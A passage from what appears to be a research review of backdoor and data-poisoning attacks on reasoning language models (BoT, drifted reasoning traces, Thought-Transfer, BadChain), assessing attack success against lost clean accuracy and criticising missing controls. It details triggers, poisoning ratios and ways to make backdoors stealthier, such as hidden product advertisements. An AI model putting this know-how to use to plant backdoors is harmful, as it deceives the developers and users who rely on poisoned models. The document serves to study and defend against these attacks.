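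A difference in measurement procedure can shift scores by as much as many of the losses in the table, even when a model has not been poisoned. For the workshop version, Zhu and colleagues took their own measurements of the original models, with five responses to each problem. R1-32B scored 96.6% on MATH-500 instead of 94.3%, and 69.3% on AIME instead of 72.6%. R1-14B scored 1.1 points higher on MATH-500 and 3.2 points lower on AIME.

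Marco-o1 changed most, with a pre-attack MATH-500 score of 93.2% in the February version and 72.0% in the workshop version. A 21-point gap for the same model means at least one of the two procedures handled it badly. Marco-o1 also had the largest supervised loss on MATH-500, so it contributes a lot to the average. The other four models lost about 1.7 points on average, just under two standard errors.

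QwQ's scores also rose, from 90.6% to 95.2% on MATH-500 and from 50.0% to 73.3% on AIME, but the February version cites the 2024 QwQ preview, while the workshop version cites the full release of March 2025. The later experiments therefore leave out the preview, which showed the clearest signs of harm.

The intended damage also changed between versions. In the workshop version, the trigger cut R1-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 93.0% to about 67%, a relative drop of 27.5%. In the February version, accuracy with the trigger was 25.0%. Both versions report 16.7% on AIME. Since the effect of removing all reasoning varied by more than 40 points on MATH-500 between two experiments by the same team, a side effect of two or three points in one of them is weak evidence about reasoning backdoors in general.

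### Shorter reasoning on clean queries

Shorter outputs on clean queries are another sign that the triggered behaviour may carry over to ordinary answers. After supervised fine-tuning with the natural phrase, R1-7B's average output on clean queries fell from 1,957 tokens to 1,487, and QwQ's fell from 1,919 to 1,212. Outputs from R1-14B, R1-32B and Marco-o1 did not get shorter.

QwQ still wrote a trace on 96.8% of clean queries, so the few skipped traces could not cause drops this large. The outputs with traces must have averaged about 1,250 tokens, roughly a third shorter than before. The model was reasoning for less time, but these shorter traces still received full credit on the format score.

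The shortening occurs with more than one trigger. With random tokens as the trigger, supervised fine-tuning reduced R1-7B's clean outputs to 1,567 tokens and QwQ's to 1,630. DPO reduced QwQ's to 1,480 but left R1-7B's slightly longer than the original, at 2,003.

Models can reason more briefly without becoming less accurate. R1-7B's output on MATH-500 shrank by about a quarter with no loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also tested a tool that stops a model's reasoning once a second model judges it sufficient. It cut R1-7B's output on MATH-500 by 69%, while accuracy rose by 1.5% in relative terms. These models often keep reasoning after they have found the answer, and cutting that part does no harm. Only QwQ's output became both much shorter and less accurate. The backdoor may have taught it to think less, but a simpler explanation is that it picked up a terser style from its clean training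 examples.

### What the poisoning-ratio curve measures

BoT shows the trade-off most clearly in an experiment on Marco-o1, where Zhu and colleagues raised the poisoning ratio from 0.1 to 0.9. At low ratios, the model kept reasoning on clean queries but often reasoned on triggered ones too. At high ratios, the attack was strong, but the model began to skip its reasoning even without the trigger. A ratio of around 0.5 gave satisfactory scores on both clean and triggered queries. The workshop version repeats the experiment on R1-1.5B and finds the same pattern, with an attack success rate below 80% at ratios under 0.2. Zhu and colleagues settled on a ratio of 0.4.

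There is a real trade-off between ASR and the format score. The curve shows how often the model confuses prompts with and without the trigger, but it doesn't measure the quality of the model's reasoning when it does reason. At a ratio of 0.9, nine in ten examples teach the model to answer at once, so it unsurprisingly learns to do that by default. There may also have been too few clean examples. If every point on the curve used 400 examples in total, as the main experiments in the workshop version do, a ratio of 0.9 would leave only 40 examples of normal reasoning.

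An attacker also has little reason to raise the poisoning ratio. With random tokens as the trigger, R1-1.5B and R1-7B reached 100% on both ASR and the format score at a ratio of 0.1. The natural phrase required a higher ratio, presumably because it is harder to distinguish from ordinary text. Raising the ratio did have some effect beyond ASR. R1-1.5B's triggered accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 17.3% in relative terms at a ratio of 0.4, compared with 12.5% at 0.1.

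Other ways of strengthening the attack did not consistently reduce the format score. On Marco-o1, longer random triggers generally raised ASR while the format score stayed about level. Switching from supervised fine-tuning to DPO also strengthened the attack. With random triggers in the February version, the switch raised the format score of four models and lowered that of R1-32B from 98.9% to 96.3%. With the natural phrase, DPO reduced clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 points on MATH-500 and 3.0 on AIME, compared with 2.2 and 6.2 under supervised fine-tuning. Those differences are within the noise, but if a stronger attack necessarily reduced accuracy, the losses should be larger under DPO.

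Adding text to a question can stop a model from reasoning without altering its weights, so its answers to clean queries cannot change. Zhu and colleagues searched for a string to add to each question, and on MATH-500 it worked on every question for R1-1.5B and 97% for R1-7B. Larger models required more searching, with at least 170 steps for R1-32B compared with at least 8 for R1-1.5B. On the two smallest models, a direct instruction not to think succeeded on only 2.5% and 3.4% of questions, and a prompt with ten worked examples, five of them poisoned, never succeeded.

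### The missing control

All the losses in the table compare a poisoned model with the original model, so they combine the effect of the backdoor with the effect of fine-tuning.

In the workshop version of BoT, the clean examples for every model except Marco-o1 used reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1-32B, which is closely related to the other R1 models but comes from a different developer than QwQ. In the February version, the sample outputs of the poisoned QwQ and R1-7B carry Marco-o1's section labels instead of their own, which suggests that these models also learned from unfamiliar data. Imitating another model's traces could shorten QwQ's reasoning and lower its scores even without a backdoor.

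A matched control would be a copy of QwQ fine-tuned the same way on the same questions, with no triggers and every reasoning trace intact. If this control stayed at 90.6% on MATH-500 and 1,900 tokens per answer, the backdoored model's drop to 87% and 1,200 tokens would be due to the poisoned data. If the control dropped to the same levels, fine-tuning alone would explain the change.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues made this kind of comparison for other backdoors in a study they summarised on the forum LessWrong in July 2026. They trained a few hundred backdoored models from six open models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. To compare utility, they used backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests or changed the sentiment of its answers, and they measured each poisoned model against one given a clean fine-tune.

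On three of Hughes and colleagues' four benchmarks, which test common-sense and science questions, the difference was mostly around zero. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, it ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of a single comparison is at most about 2.5 points, and the largest differences are probably real differences between models. Hughes and colleagues take them as evidence that simple fine-tuning attacks also affect answers when the trigger is absent. But the differences go in both directions, so the poison changed the models' answers without making them consistently worse. Because there was only one clean fine-tune, we also can't tell how much two clean models trained with different random seeds would differ.

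Many tokens other than the trigger also made the poisoned models comply with harmful requests, a more serious problem that none of the four benchmarks would reveal. Most of the models still refused clean harmful requests without the trigger, but Hughes and colleagues found the problem by adding random vocabulary tokens to such requests. For Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle of the candidates. The equivalent test for BoT would be to add unrelated phrases to ordinary questions and count how often the model stops reasoning, because a format score on plain questions would miss this weakness.

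The study shows that a poisoned model can match its control on standard tests, and that the exceptions may be specific to one benchmark. It does not settle whether BoT harms ordinary answers, because none of the backdoors in its utility comparison suppressed reasoning and none of the benchmarks requires a long reasoning trace.

### How far the charge against BoT holds

Hu and colleagues claim that BoT does noticeable harm, citing the retitled version of the paper, whose main result for clean queries is the format score. Wu (2025), who co-wrote the BoT paper, gave the opposite impression in a recorded talk that April, *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models*, describing "very slight harm to normal performance".

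Wu's description fits the measurements better. The attack on R1-7B was among the strongest, and the model still answered clean questions about as well as before, so a model can learn to skip reasoning on a trigger without reasoning worse elsewhere. Across all five models, scores on MATH-500 probably fell by one or two points, but the doubtful baselines make the size of the loss uncertain, and fine-tuning alone might explain it.

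Only QwQ's results give the survey's claim much support. Its accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell under both training methods and with both kinds of trigger, and its reasoning got shorter each time. But all of these comparisons use the same borrowed baseline, so an error in it would make them all wrong. Testing a poisoned QwQ and a copy fine-tuned on clean data on several hundred problems of AIME difficulty would show whether the backdoor caused the drop in accuracy.

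## What happens when the reasoning traces themselves are poisoned

BoT deletes the reasoning trace from its poisoned examples. Two later studies kept the trace but changed its content, leaving the question and the final answer correct. This kind of poison is hard to spot because people who check a dataset usually compare its answers with known solutions and rarely read thousands of words of reasoning.

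The two studies' results differ on both attack strength and utility. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports a weak attack, in models that did worse on hard mathematics than a clean-trained one. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong attack, in models whose benchmark scores rose. The teams share some members, and both mainly used 1,000 worked problems from *s1* (2025), which describes a cheap way to turn an ordinary chat model into a reasoning model.

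### Traces that drift to another problem

Foerster and colleagues chose four problems of the same form. One asks for the remainder when x! (the product of the whole numbers up to x) is divided by 1,000, and another asks the same about the product of the first x Fibonacci numbers. In a poisoned example, the trace starts on the question asked, then switches to one of the other problems on the claim that the two are equivalent, and solves that one. The final answer is still correct for the original question. The question itself is the trigger, so the attack doesn't need a trigger phrase.

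They added between 30 and 210 poisoned examples to the 1,000 clean ones, making about 3% to 17% of the data poisoned, and fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights. They asked each model 400 questions of the four types, using new values of x. A trace counted as drifted only if it ended on the wrong problem, and an answer counted only if it was recognisably about a different problem. The last two rows of the table are for coding puzzles about intervals and sequences. All figures are percentages. GPQA is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

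| Training data | Traces drifted | Answers drifted | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 26.7 | 49.0 | 84.0 |
| Clean examples only | – | – | 43.3 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| 30 poisoned examples added | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 59.1 | 87.2 |
| 60 | 10.25 | 3.25 | 33.3 | 55.1 | 87.4 |
| 90 | 23.75 | 5.5 | 33.3 | 56.1 | 90.8 |
| 120 | 30.75 | 4.5 | 33.3 | 54.5 | 87.2 |
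| 150 | 58.0 | 11.75 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 88.6 |
| 180 | 57.5 | 13.0 | 36.6 | 55.1 | 90.2 |
| 210 | 63.75 | 14.0 | 33.3 | 57.6 | 89.8 |
| 210 (interval puzzles) | 41.25 | 9.25 | 33.3 | 56.6 | 88.2 |
| 210 (sequence puzzles) | 35.75 | 8.25 | 33.3 | 56.1 | 88.2 |

At the highest dose, 63.75% of the traces drifted but only 14% of the answers did. The attack success rate therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to corrupt the reasoning or the answers.

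The share of correct answers to these questions also fell very little, from 73% at the lowest dose to 68% at the highest. This makes the answers look safer than they were, because the factorial and Fibonacci problems both have the answer 0 for every x from 15 upwards, and a model that solved the wrong one would still be marked correct. Foerster and colleagues also found answers that returned to the original question but copied the value from the drifted trace. Their rule for drifted answers would not count these, so 14% is probably an underestimate.

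### Why most of the answers stayed correct

Foerster and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between traces and answers. The first is self-correction, in which the model detects a problem and returns to the question. At the highest dose, they found explicit discussion of the mismatch in only 17 of 680 traces. One of these traces alternated between the factorial and Fibonacci problems, raised the possibility that the question had been badly translated from Chinese, and then solved the wrong problem.

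Self-correction within the trace can't explain the gap, because a trace that returns to the original question doesn't count as drifted and so isn't included in the 63.75%. The answers must have recovered after the trace ended.

That leaves Foerster and colleagues' second reason, a separation between the trace and the answer. They suspect that their models linked the drift to the marker that opens the trace, and correct reasoning to the one that opens the answer. Some outputs contained extra markers by mistake, and the reasoning changed direction at each one. When they trained a model with an artificial marker at the start of the answer as well as in the trace, the share of drifted answers rose from 14% to 19.25%.

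Foerster and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation. Every poisoned training example pairs a drifted trace with a correct answer, so a model can fit these examples better by ignoring the drift when it answers. In one variant, they corrupted the final answers too, but only for the last of the three links between problems. The model then gave drifted answers to 84% of the test questions for that link, compared with an average of 14% for the other two, whose training answers were still correct.

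Foerster and colleagues describe the gap as an emergent form of robustness, but the 84% suggests that most of it came from the attacker's decision to keep the answers correct. The attack was weak because it had to be stealthy, so the result shows a trade-off between strength and stealth. It doesn't show that a stronger attack would have reduced utility.

### How well models recover from bad reasoning

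Self-correction could still limit other attacks, and two teams have tested it directly by inserting bad reasoning into the traces of models without a backdoor. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine open models, changed them at a chosen point and let the same model continue. Some changes added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and others added an unrelated Wikipedia passage. The models usually still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered better, and early changes were harder to recover from. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

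Recovery made the traces longer. An unrelated passage lengthened the rest of the trace by more than 50% in every model, and by much more in some. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" also became more common immediately after most of the changes. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace, the content stayed correct but much of this doubt was removed, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change.

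In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found much weaker recovery. They started the trace with reasoning about a different question, or with a wrong solution to the right question. Accuracy fell for every kind of unhelpful opening, by up to 92% of its original value. With a short irrelevant opening, the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest. The models could usually recognise irrelevant reasoning when asked about it, but often continued it when it appeared in their own trace.

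The two experiments differ in how much good reasoning the model had to return to. Von Recum and colleagues usually left some of the model's own correct work in place, and they used only problems that all the models could solve. Yang and colleagues started the model on bad reasoning, with nothing before it. Foerster and colleagues report that the drift in their poisoned models often began immediately, which is closer to the harder case that Yang and colleagues tested.

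Yang and colleagues also read 30 cases in which their 70-billion-parameter model had recovered from a short irrelevant opening. In 16 it identified the problem during the trace, in nine it returned to the question only in its final response, and the other five were lucky guesses. In those nine cases, a model without a backdoor gave an answer that didn't follow from its trace, so the separation between trace and answer that Foerster and colleagues saw may not come entirely from their poisoned data. But neither experiment on recovery used a poisoned model. A backdoored model has learned to follow the wrong path, so it may recover less often than these results suggest.

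### Did the drift reduce ordinary performance?

Foerster and colleagues trained a control model on the clean examples alone. The nine poisoned models scored between 23.3% and 36.6% on AIME, compared with 43.3% for the control. All nine scored above the control on GPQA. On MATH-500, three scored higher and six lower, with an average loss of 0.4 points. Only the results on AIME, the harder of the two mathematics tests, hint at a real loss in performance.

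However, AIME has only 30 problems. The control solved 13, six of the poisoned models solved 10 each, and the other three solved 11, 9 and 7. All nine poisoned models could have scored lower by chance, because they are all compared with the same single run of the control. If that run happened to get three extra problems right, every poisoned model would look worse.

Scores on AIME vary widely from run to run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, and the variation was largest on AIME and another test of similar size. Foerster and colleagues turned off random sampling, which should remove most of this variation, although large models can still give different outputs, according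 to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025). Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that changing the hardware could move a model's AIME score by as much as 8 points.

The scores also don't change steadily with the dose. At the lowest dose, none of the model's traces drifted in the test, so the backdoor hadn't taken hold. Yet this model scored 30.0% on AIME, 13 points below the control. A backdoor that never activates is unlikely to cause such a drop, so either the control scored high by chance or something else about the extra training examples lowered the score.

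The model with this failed backdoor also serves as a second control. The model with the strongest attack scored 3.3 points higher than this control on AIME, 2.6 points higher on MATH-500 and 1.5 points lower on GPQA. All three differences are small enough to be chance, so the models showed no clear loss of utility as the share of drifted traces rose from 0 to 64%.

Thirty problems are enough to reveal a collapse, such as a fall from 13 correct answers to two, but not to distinguish a ten-point loss from no loss. Each model would have to answer about 190 problems for a drop from 43% to 33% to reach two standard errors. It would also help to train several clean models with different seeds, and a control on the 210 extra questions with their traces intact. Without that control, we can't separate the effect of the drift from the effect of training on hundreds of near-identical problems.

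### Adding a habit and leaving the reasoning intact

Chaudhari and colleagues used a different kind of poison. They added an extra theme, such as a recommendation for a fictional textbook, to the traces of ten chemistry problems among the 1,000 training examples. Each trace still solved its problem correctly. They then asked the trained model about something that appeared nowhere in the training data, such as which books to study, so the trigger is a topic.

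The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. With 1% of the examples poisoned, the model recommended the fictional textbook in 79% of its answers about learning resources for organic chemistry, and never on other topics. In another version, the same kind of chemistry problems contained an advertisement for a VPN, a service that encrypts internet traffic. The model then recommended that VPN in 69% of its answers about online privacy, a subject with no obvious connection to chemistry. The attack was strongest in a programming experiment with 20,000 examples, where the model imported an unverified software library in 98% of the relevant programs.

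The attack was much weaker when the hidden behaviour was a false belief. Chaudhari and colleagues tried to teach the model that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic, a basic error in chemistry, and succeeded in 43% of answers. A false claim that a VPN gives complete anonymity appeared in 22%. Their headline figure of over 70% holds for only two of the five attacks.

Chaudhari and colleagues think the false beliefs were weaker because they competed with correct information from pretraining. If so, existing knowledge can weaken backdoors in the weights as well as those in the prompt.

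Self-correction also weakened the false beliefs somewhat. When Chaudhari and colleagues extended the model's reasoning from 512 tokens to 2,048, the attack success rate fell by 12%. But the false belief returned at 4,096 tokens and above, so longer reasoning is not a dependable defence. The advertisements succeeded about 80% of the time however long the model reasoned, presumably because a product recommendation contains no mistake for the model to correct.

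### What the benchmark gains are measured against

Chaudhari and colleagues report that poisoned models scored 10 to 15 percentage points higher on standard benchmarks than the original Qwen model, which had not been trained on reasoning traces. The table shows the scores for the two VPN attacks. The last row comes from *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning Eliciting Efficient Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), in which a different team fine-tuned the same Qwen model on clean data of the same kind.

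| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0 | 39.4 | 20.0 |
| Poisoned to advertise a VPN | 88.2 | 51.0 | 33.3 |
| Poisoned to overstate what a VPN does | 88.2 | 45.5 | 33.3 |
| Trained on clean data by another team | 88.2 | 51.0 | 30.0 |

The model that advertises a VPN gained between 10 and 13 points on each test, but the clean-trained model has the same scores on MATH-500 and GPQA and solved only one fewer problem on AIME. These tests aren't precise enough to show that the models are so closely matched, and the two teams may have used different dataset versions and test settings. Still, the gain probably came from the 990 clean examples, which would probably have helped the model just as much without the ten poisoned ones.

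Measuring a backdoor's effect on utility requires a matched control trained on the unpoisoned version of the same data. If the poisoned model is compared only with the original model, a large gain from the training could hide a loss from the poison. For example, if clean training raised a score by 12 points and the backdoor lowered it by three, the poisoned model would still score nine points higher than the original.

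All nine models that Foerster and colleagues poisoned scored higher than their original versions on GPQA and MATH-500, and eight scored higher on AIME. *Thought-Transfer* uses the same comparison, which would count almost all of these models as improved rather than damaged.

Chaudhari and colleagues did include a clean-trained model in one experiment, which varied the poisoning ratio from zero to 2%. They plot the benchmark results without giving the scores, and describe performance as stable across the range. This is better evidence that the backdoor did little harm than the main reported gain is, but it doesn't show that the poison helped.

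The comparison with the original model still matters to someone choosing a dataset. A developer who trains on a public dataset and sees a ten-point gain has good reason to keep the new model. Without a clean copy of the dataset to compare it with, the developer wouldn't notice that a backdoor had reduced the gain by one or two points. An attacker who publishes useful data can therefore use a backdoor that lowers performance somewhat, as long as the dataset as a whole still helps.

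### Model size and poisoning ratio

Attack success rose from zero with clean data to more than 80% when 2% of the examples were poisoned, with most of the increase coming by 1%. Benchmark scores stayed stable, so Chaudhari and colleagues found no trade-off over this range. The range is narrow, though. Even at 2%, only 20 of the 1,000 traces were poisoned, and each of those contained a correct solution. The results therefore provide little evidence about ratios like the 17% that Foerster and colleagues reached.

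Larger models were easier to attack and learned better from the data. In Chaudhari and colleagues' tests before further training, the attack succeeded 60% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and 81% of the time on one with 14 billion. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights improved on the benchmarks after training on the poisoned dataset, while those with 1.5 and 3 billion got worse.

The small models' losses may have occurred because the backdoor used up scarce capacity, or because long reasoning traces are too difficult for small models to learn from, in which case clean data would have done the same harm. Training a model of each size on clean data would show which explanation is right. Attack success and benchmark scores rose together during training, and attack success levelled off after three or four passes through the data. The model seems to have learned the backdoor in the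 same way as the useful reasoning.

### Conflict with the ordinary task

The most obvious difference between the two studies is what models learn from the poisoned traces. Foerster and colleagues taught their models that two different problems were the same, which leads to wrong answers if the model acts on it. The advertisements in *Thought-Transfer* added a habit but left the chemistry intact, and a model can learn to recommend a textbook without getting worse at solving the problem.

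The final answers in the training data also mattered. Foerster and colleagues tested their models on the same kinds of question that appeared in the poisoned examples, where the correct answers trained the models to resist the attack. Chaudhari and colleagues tested theirs on topics missing from the training data, so the model saw no examples of unbiased answers about VPNs. The measures of success differed too, and mentioning a product is easier than replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Because the models, doses and training methods also differed, the contrast between 79% and 14% can't be attributed to conflict alone.

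*Thought-Transfer* makes a cleaner comparison, using the same model, chemistry problems and poisoning ratio for the textbook advertisement and the false belief about aromatic molecules. Attack success was 79% for the advertisement and 43% for the false belief. This is good evidence that a backdoor is weaker when it contradicts something the model has already learned.

The same principle should apply to utility. A harmless extra habit creates little conflict between the clean and poisoned parts of the training loss. A backdoor that teaches false mathematics could interfere with ordinary work, unless the model learns to confine it to triggered queries. A backdoor's effect on utility should therefore depend less on how often it succeeds than on whether the hidden behaviour conflicts with the ordinary task.

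The evidence for this is weaker on utility than on attack strength. The model with the false belief about VPNs scored 5.5 points lower on GPQA than the one that advertised them, as the principle predicts, but with 198 questions the standard error of that difference is about 5 points. The two models tied on MATH-500 and AIME. Foerster and colleagues' drifting models also learned something false, yet showed no clear loss as the attack got stronger, perhaps because they learned to confine the drift to a few kinds of question. Foerster and colleagues trained an artificial marker into the drifted traces and found it in none of the benchmark traces.

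## Why backdoors planted in the prompt succeed or fail

Hu and colleagues expect both the model's knowledge and its safety training to weaken a backdoor in the prompt. These are separate obstacles, so an attack could overcome one but not the other. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to a sum must overcome the model's knowledge of arithmetic, while one who wants help with a crime must overcome its training to refuse.

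### Adding a step to correct reasoning

BadChain, the example Hu and colleagues give, tests only the first obstacle. Xiang and colleagues published it in January 2024 and ran it on GPT-4, PaLM2, GPT-3.5 and Llama2, which are now several generations old. Each prompt began with a few worked examples, each with a question, reasoning steps and an answer. In some of these, Xiang and colleagues added a trigger to the question and a false step after the correct ones. For a mathematics problem, the false step multiplied the result by a fixed number. The attack succeeded if the model added the same kind of step when answering a new question that contained the trigger.

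The six tasks were three sets of mathematics problems, one set each of multiple-choice common-sense questions and yes-or-no questions, and a puzzle about joining the last letters of words. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 97.0% on GPT-4, 87.1% on PaLM2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama2. A simpler attack, which changes the answers in the examples without adding a step, never succeeded on more than 18.3% of triggered questions. Poisoning more of the examples did not help.

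The simpler examples show correct reasoning followed by an answer that contradicts it. A model that works through a new question reaches the right answer, and nothing in its reasoning leads it to change that answer. BadChain adds a false reasoning step to the examples that justifies the change. When Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger in examples that contained this step, it usually described the trigger as a signal for an extra operation. Without the step, GPT-4 responded that the trigger played no significant role, though its response seemed to reflect that some of the answers had changed.

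The model's reasoning defeats a crude backdoor in the prompt. BadChain avoids this by keeping the correct reasoning and adding a rule at the end, much as the advertisements in *Thought-Transfer* left the chemistry unchanged.

Questions of fact test more directly whether the prompt can override what a model knows. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve attacks, including one that plants false documents where a model looks up its answers. This attack succeeded on at least 90% of questions for all nine models and all three question sets. Poisoned worked examples did much worse on the same questions with the stronger models. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 67% to 72% on Llama-2-7B.

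These results suggest that a strong model can use its knowledge to resist a few misleading examples, but not a document that appears to contain the answer. However, the benchmark does not show which questions each model could answer unaided, so some of the documents may have filled a gap in the model's knowledge. Models that retrieve documents are also meant to rely on them.

### Adding the false step and reaching the target answer

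BadChain's attack success rate (ASR) counts responses that contain the false step. Xiang and colleagues also report a stricter score, the share of triggered questions on which the model gives exactly the answer the attacker wanted. With one of the triggers, GPT-4 added the false step 82.4% of the time on MATH, a set of competition problems, but reached the target answer only 47.1% of the time.

To reach the target, the model must solve the problem and then apply the false step correctly. GPT-4 solved 71.5% of the MATH problems without an attack. If it added the false step equally often to problems it could and couldn't solve, it would reach the target on about 59% of all the problems. The remaining shortfall may come from mistakes in the extra calculation, or from hard problems where the longer reasoning went wrong.

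Llama2 also added the false step to 82.4% of these problems, as often as GPT-4 did, but it reached the target on only 5.0% because it was far worse at the mathematics. It would be almost useless to an attacker who needs one particular number, but either model would suit an attacker who wants any wrong answer. The stricter score therefore tends to be higher for attacks on capable models, so a higher score on a better model does not show that the model is easier to manipulate.

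On yes-or-no questions, the stricter score has the opposite flaw of counting ordinary mistakes as successes, because the target is the wrong answer. Simple poisoning that kept the reasoning steps had an ASR of zero on GPT-3.5 for these questions, yet the model gave the target answer on 25.6% of them.

### What a poisoned prompt does to clean answers

Hu and colleagues' table lists BadChain's loss of clean accuracy as negligible, which is right for GPT-4 but not for every model. GPT-3.5's accuracy on clean MATH problems fell from 59.6% to 42.6% with one trigger and to 49.1% with another. Llama2's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 49.6% to 45.8% or 30.5%, depending on the trigger. Llama2's scores are consistent with a test of 131 questions, so the smaller drop is only five questions and could be chance, while the larger is about three standard errors.

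Both scores come from the same weights, and the prompts differ only in the poison. This makes the unpoisoned prompt a nearly perfect control, and a better one than most fine-tuning studies have.

The table gives averages over the six tasks for the two types of trigger, a string of characters and a rare phrase. All figures are for ordinary prompting with one response per question. Losses are in percentage points.

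| Model | ASR, characters | Clean accuracy lost | ASR, phrase | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.4% | 0.9 | 97.6% | 1.2 |
| PaLM2 | 88.8% | 0.6 | 76.2% | 6.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.7% | 5.2 | 83.1% | 2.8 |
| Llama2 | 71.8% | 4.1 | 80.9% | 9.9 |

A stronger attack did not always reduce utility more. The trigger with the higher ASR caused the larger utility loss on Llama2 and, by a trivial margin, on GPT-4, but the smaller loss on PaLM2 and GPT-3.5. Across models, the attack was strongest on GPT-4, which lost almost no utility, and weakest on Llama2, which lost the most. A capable model seems better at learning both to add the step when the trigger is present and to leave it out otherwise.

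An attack can also fail and still lower clean accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues used the simpler poisoning and kept the reasoning steps, the attack succeeded on only 2.4% of triggered MATH problems with GPT-3.5, but clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 39.0%, a larger drop than either version of BadChain caused. The examples contradicted themselves, which may have made them worse guides to solving the problems.

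In the same experiments, another version of the simple poisoning reduced GPT-3.5's clean accuracy on the letter puzzle from 74.5% to 0.5%. The drop came from the removal of the reasoning steps from the examples, which led the model to try to answer immediately. With the steps restored and the poison still in place, accuracy was 74.4%.

A prompt backdoor can severely reduce accuracy on clean inputs if the prompt contains no clean examples. When Liu and colleagues poisoned every example in their GSM8K prompts, GPT-4o's clean accuracy fell from 72.5% to 4.6%, and seven of the eight models lost more than three quarters of their original accuracy. Nothing in such a prompt shows that the false step belongs only with the trigger, so a model is likely to add it every time. The loss is probably due to the backdoor activating without its trigger, and the model may still be able to solve the problems.

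On the four other tasks, where some examples were clean, the median loss in accuracy across the eight models was less than one point. Six of the 32 results were losses of more than ten points, and the largest was 46 points, for GPT-3.5 on one set of word problems. Some baselines look unreliable. GPT-4o scored 47.5% on common-sense questions before poisoning and 73.8% after. The 47.5% probably reflects a formatting or scoring problem, because the much weaker Llama-2-7B scored 67.2% on the same questions without poison.

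A prompt can therefore damage clean answers without any change to the weights, but the damage depends heavily on how the attacker writes it.

### How easily the attack breaks

BadChain's ASR is high on average but sensitive to small changes. In the main experiments, the trigger always came at the end of the question. When Xiang and colleagues moved it to the middle or the beginning of the new question, GPT-4's ASR on GSM8K fell from 97.0% to 6.0% and 10.0%, respectively. On the three tasks without mathematics, ASR stayed above 90% in both positions.

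The number of examples matters too. When Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DarkMind*, gave BadChain only one example, it reached the target on 10% of arithmetic and common-sense questions. Their own attack needs no examples because it puts the rule in the instructions of a customised app. With a common word as the trigger, it reached the target on 93% of yes-or-no questions on GPT-4o, compared with 52% for BadChain.

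*BackdoorLLM* reports a replication of BadChain on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama2. The five tasks other than GSM8K used the original number of poisoned examples, and on these ASR was 31 to 54 percentage points lower than in the 2024 results for the same type of trigger. On common-sense questions, it was 12.9% instead of 66.4%. *BackdoorLLM* describes the replicated rates as "slightly lower" and suggests that reduced-precision weights may be the cause. A gap this large means that one study's ASR is a poor guide to how well the same attack will work elsewhere, even on the same model.

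The replication also reports that Llama-3-70B's "benign accuracy" on GSM8K falls from 88.5% to 0.9% under attack. The 0.9% is probably accuracy on *triggered* questions rather than evidence of an enormous loss of utility. On the yes-or-no task, accuracy and target-answer rate add up to almost exactly 100% for each of the five models, as we would expect if both scores came from the same questions, because every answer is either right or the one the attacker wanted. These figures therefore shouldn't be cited as clean accuracy.

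### The same goal through the prompt and through the weights

To test whether backdoors are weaker when planted in the prompt than through fine-tuning, researchers need to give both kinds of attack the same goal on the same model. Liu and colleagues did this for text classification. The attacker chose one category, and the attack succeeded if the model assigned text containing the trigger to that category. The table shows averages for four prompt attacks and seven fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B.

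| Task | Categories | ASR through the prompt | ASR through fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 76% | 75% |
| SMS (spam messages) | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 45% | 80% |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia topics) | 14 | 23% | 87% |

Fine-tuning has a clear advantage on three of the four tasks. The tie on SST-2 is less informative, because a model that ignores the trigger still puts some of the text in the attacker's category. The simplest fine-tuning attack has an attack success rate (ASR) of 51.5%, 54.0%, 27.4% and 7.9% on the four tasks, close to the 50%, 50%, 25% and 7.1% we would expect if the trigger did nothing. Weak attacks therefore get a higher ASR on tasks with only two categories, which leaves less room for a difference between attacks.

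The averages also combine strong and weak attacks. The best prompt attack, which states the rule in the instructions, reached 100% on both two-category tasks and 98% on AG News. On DBpedia it reached 50%, but 87% with the 13-billion-parameter version of the model. Most of the failures came from attacks that used examples, and a few examples cannot illustrate DBpedia's fourteen categories well.

The fine-tuned models were also more accurate on clean queries, scoring 97% to 98% on DBpedia compared with 73% to 80% for the poisoned prompts. But fine-tuning also trained the models on the task, and the comparison has no unpoisoned baseline for either kind of attack, so it doesn't show that fine-tuned backdoors reduce accuracy less.

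*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) makes a similar comparison for false reasoning steps on newer models. It tests BadChain, a prompt attack, against a modified version of an earlier fine-tuning method. The table shows how often each model added the false step.

| Model | Through the prompt | Through fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
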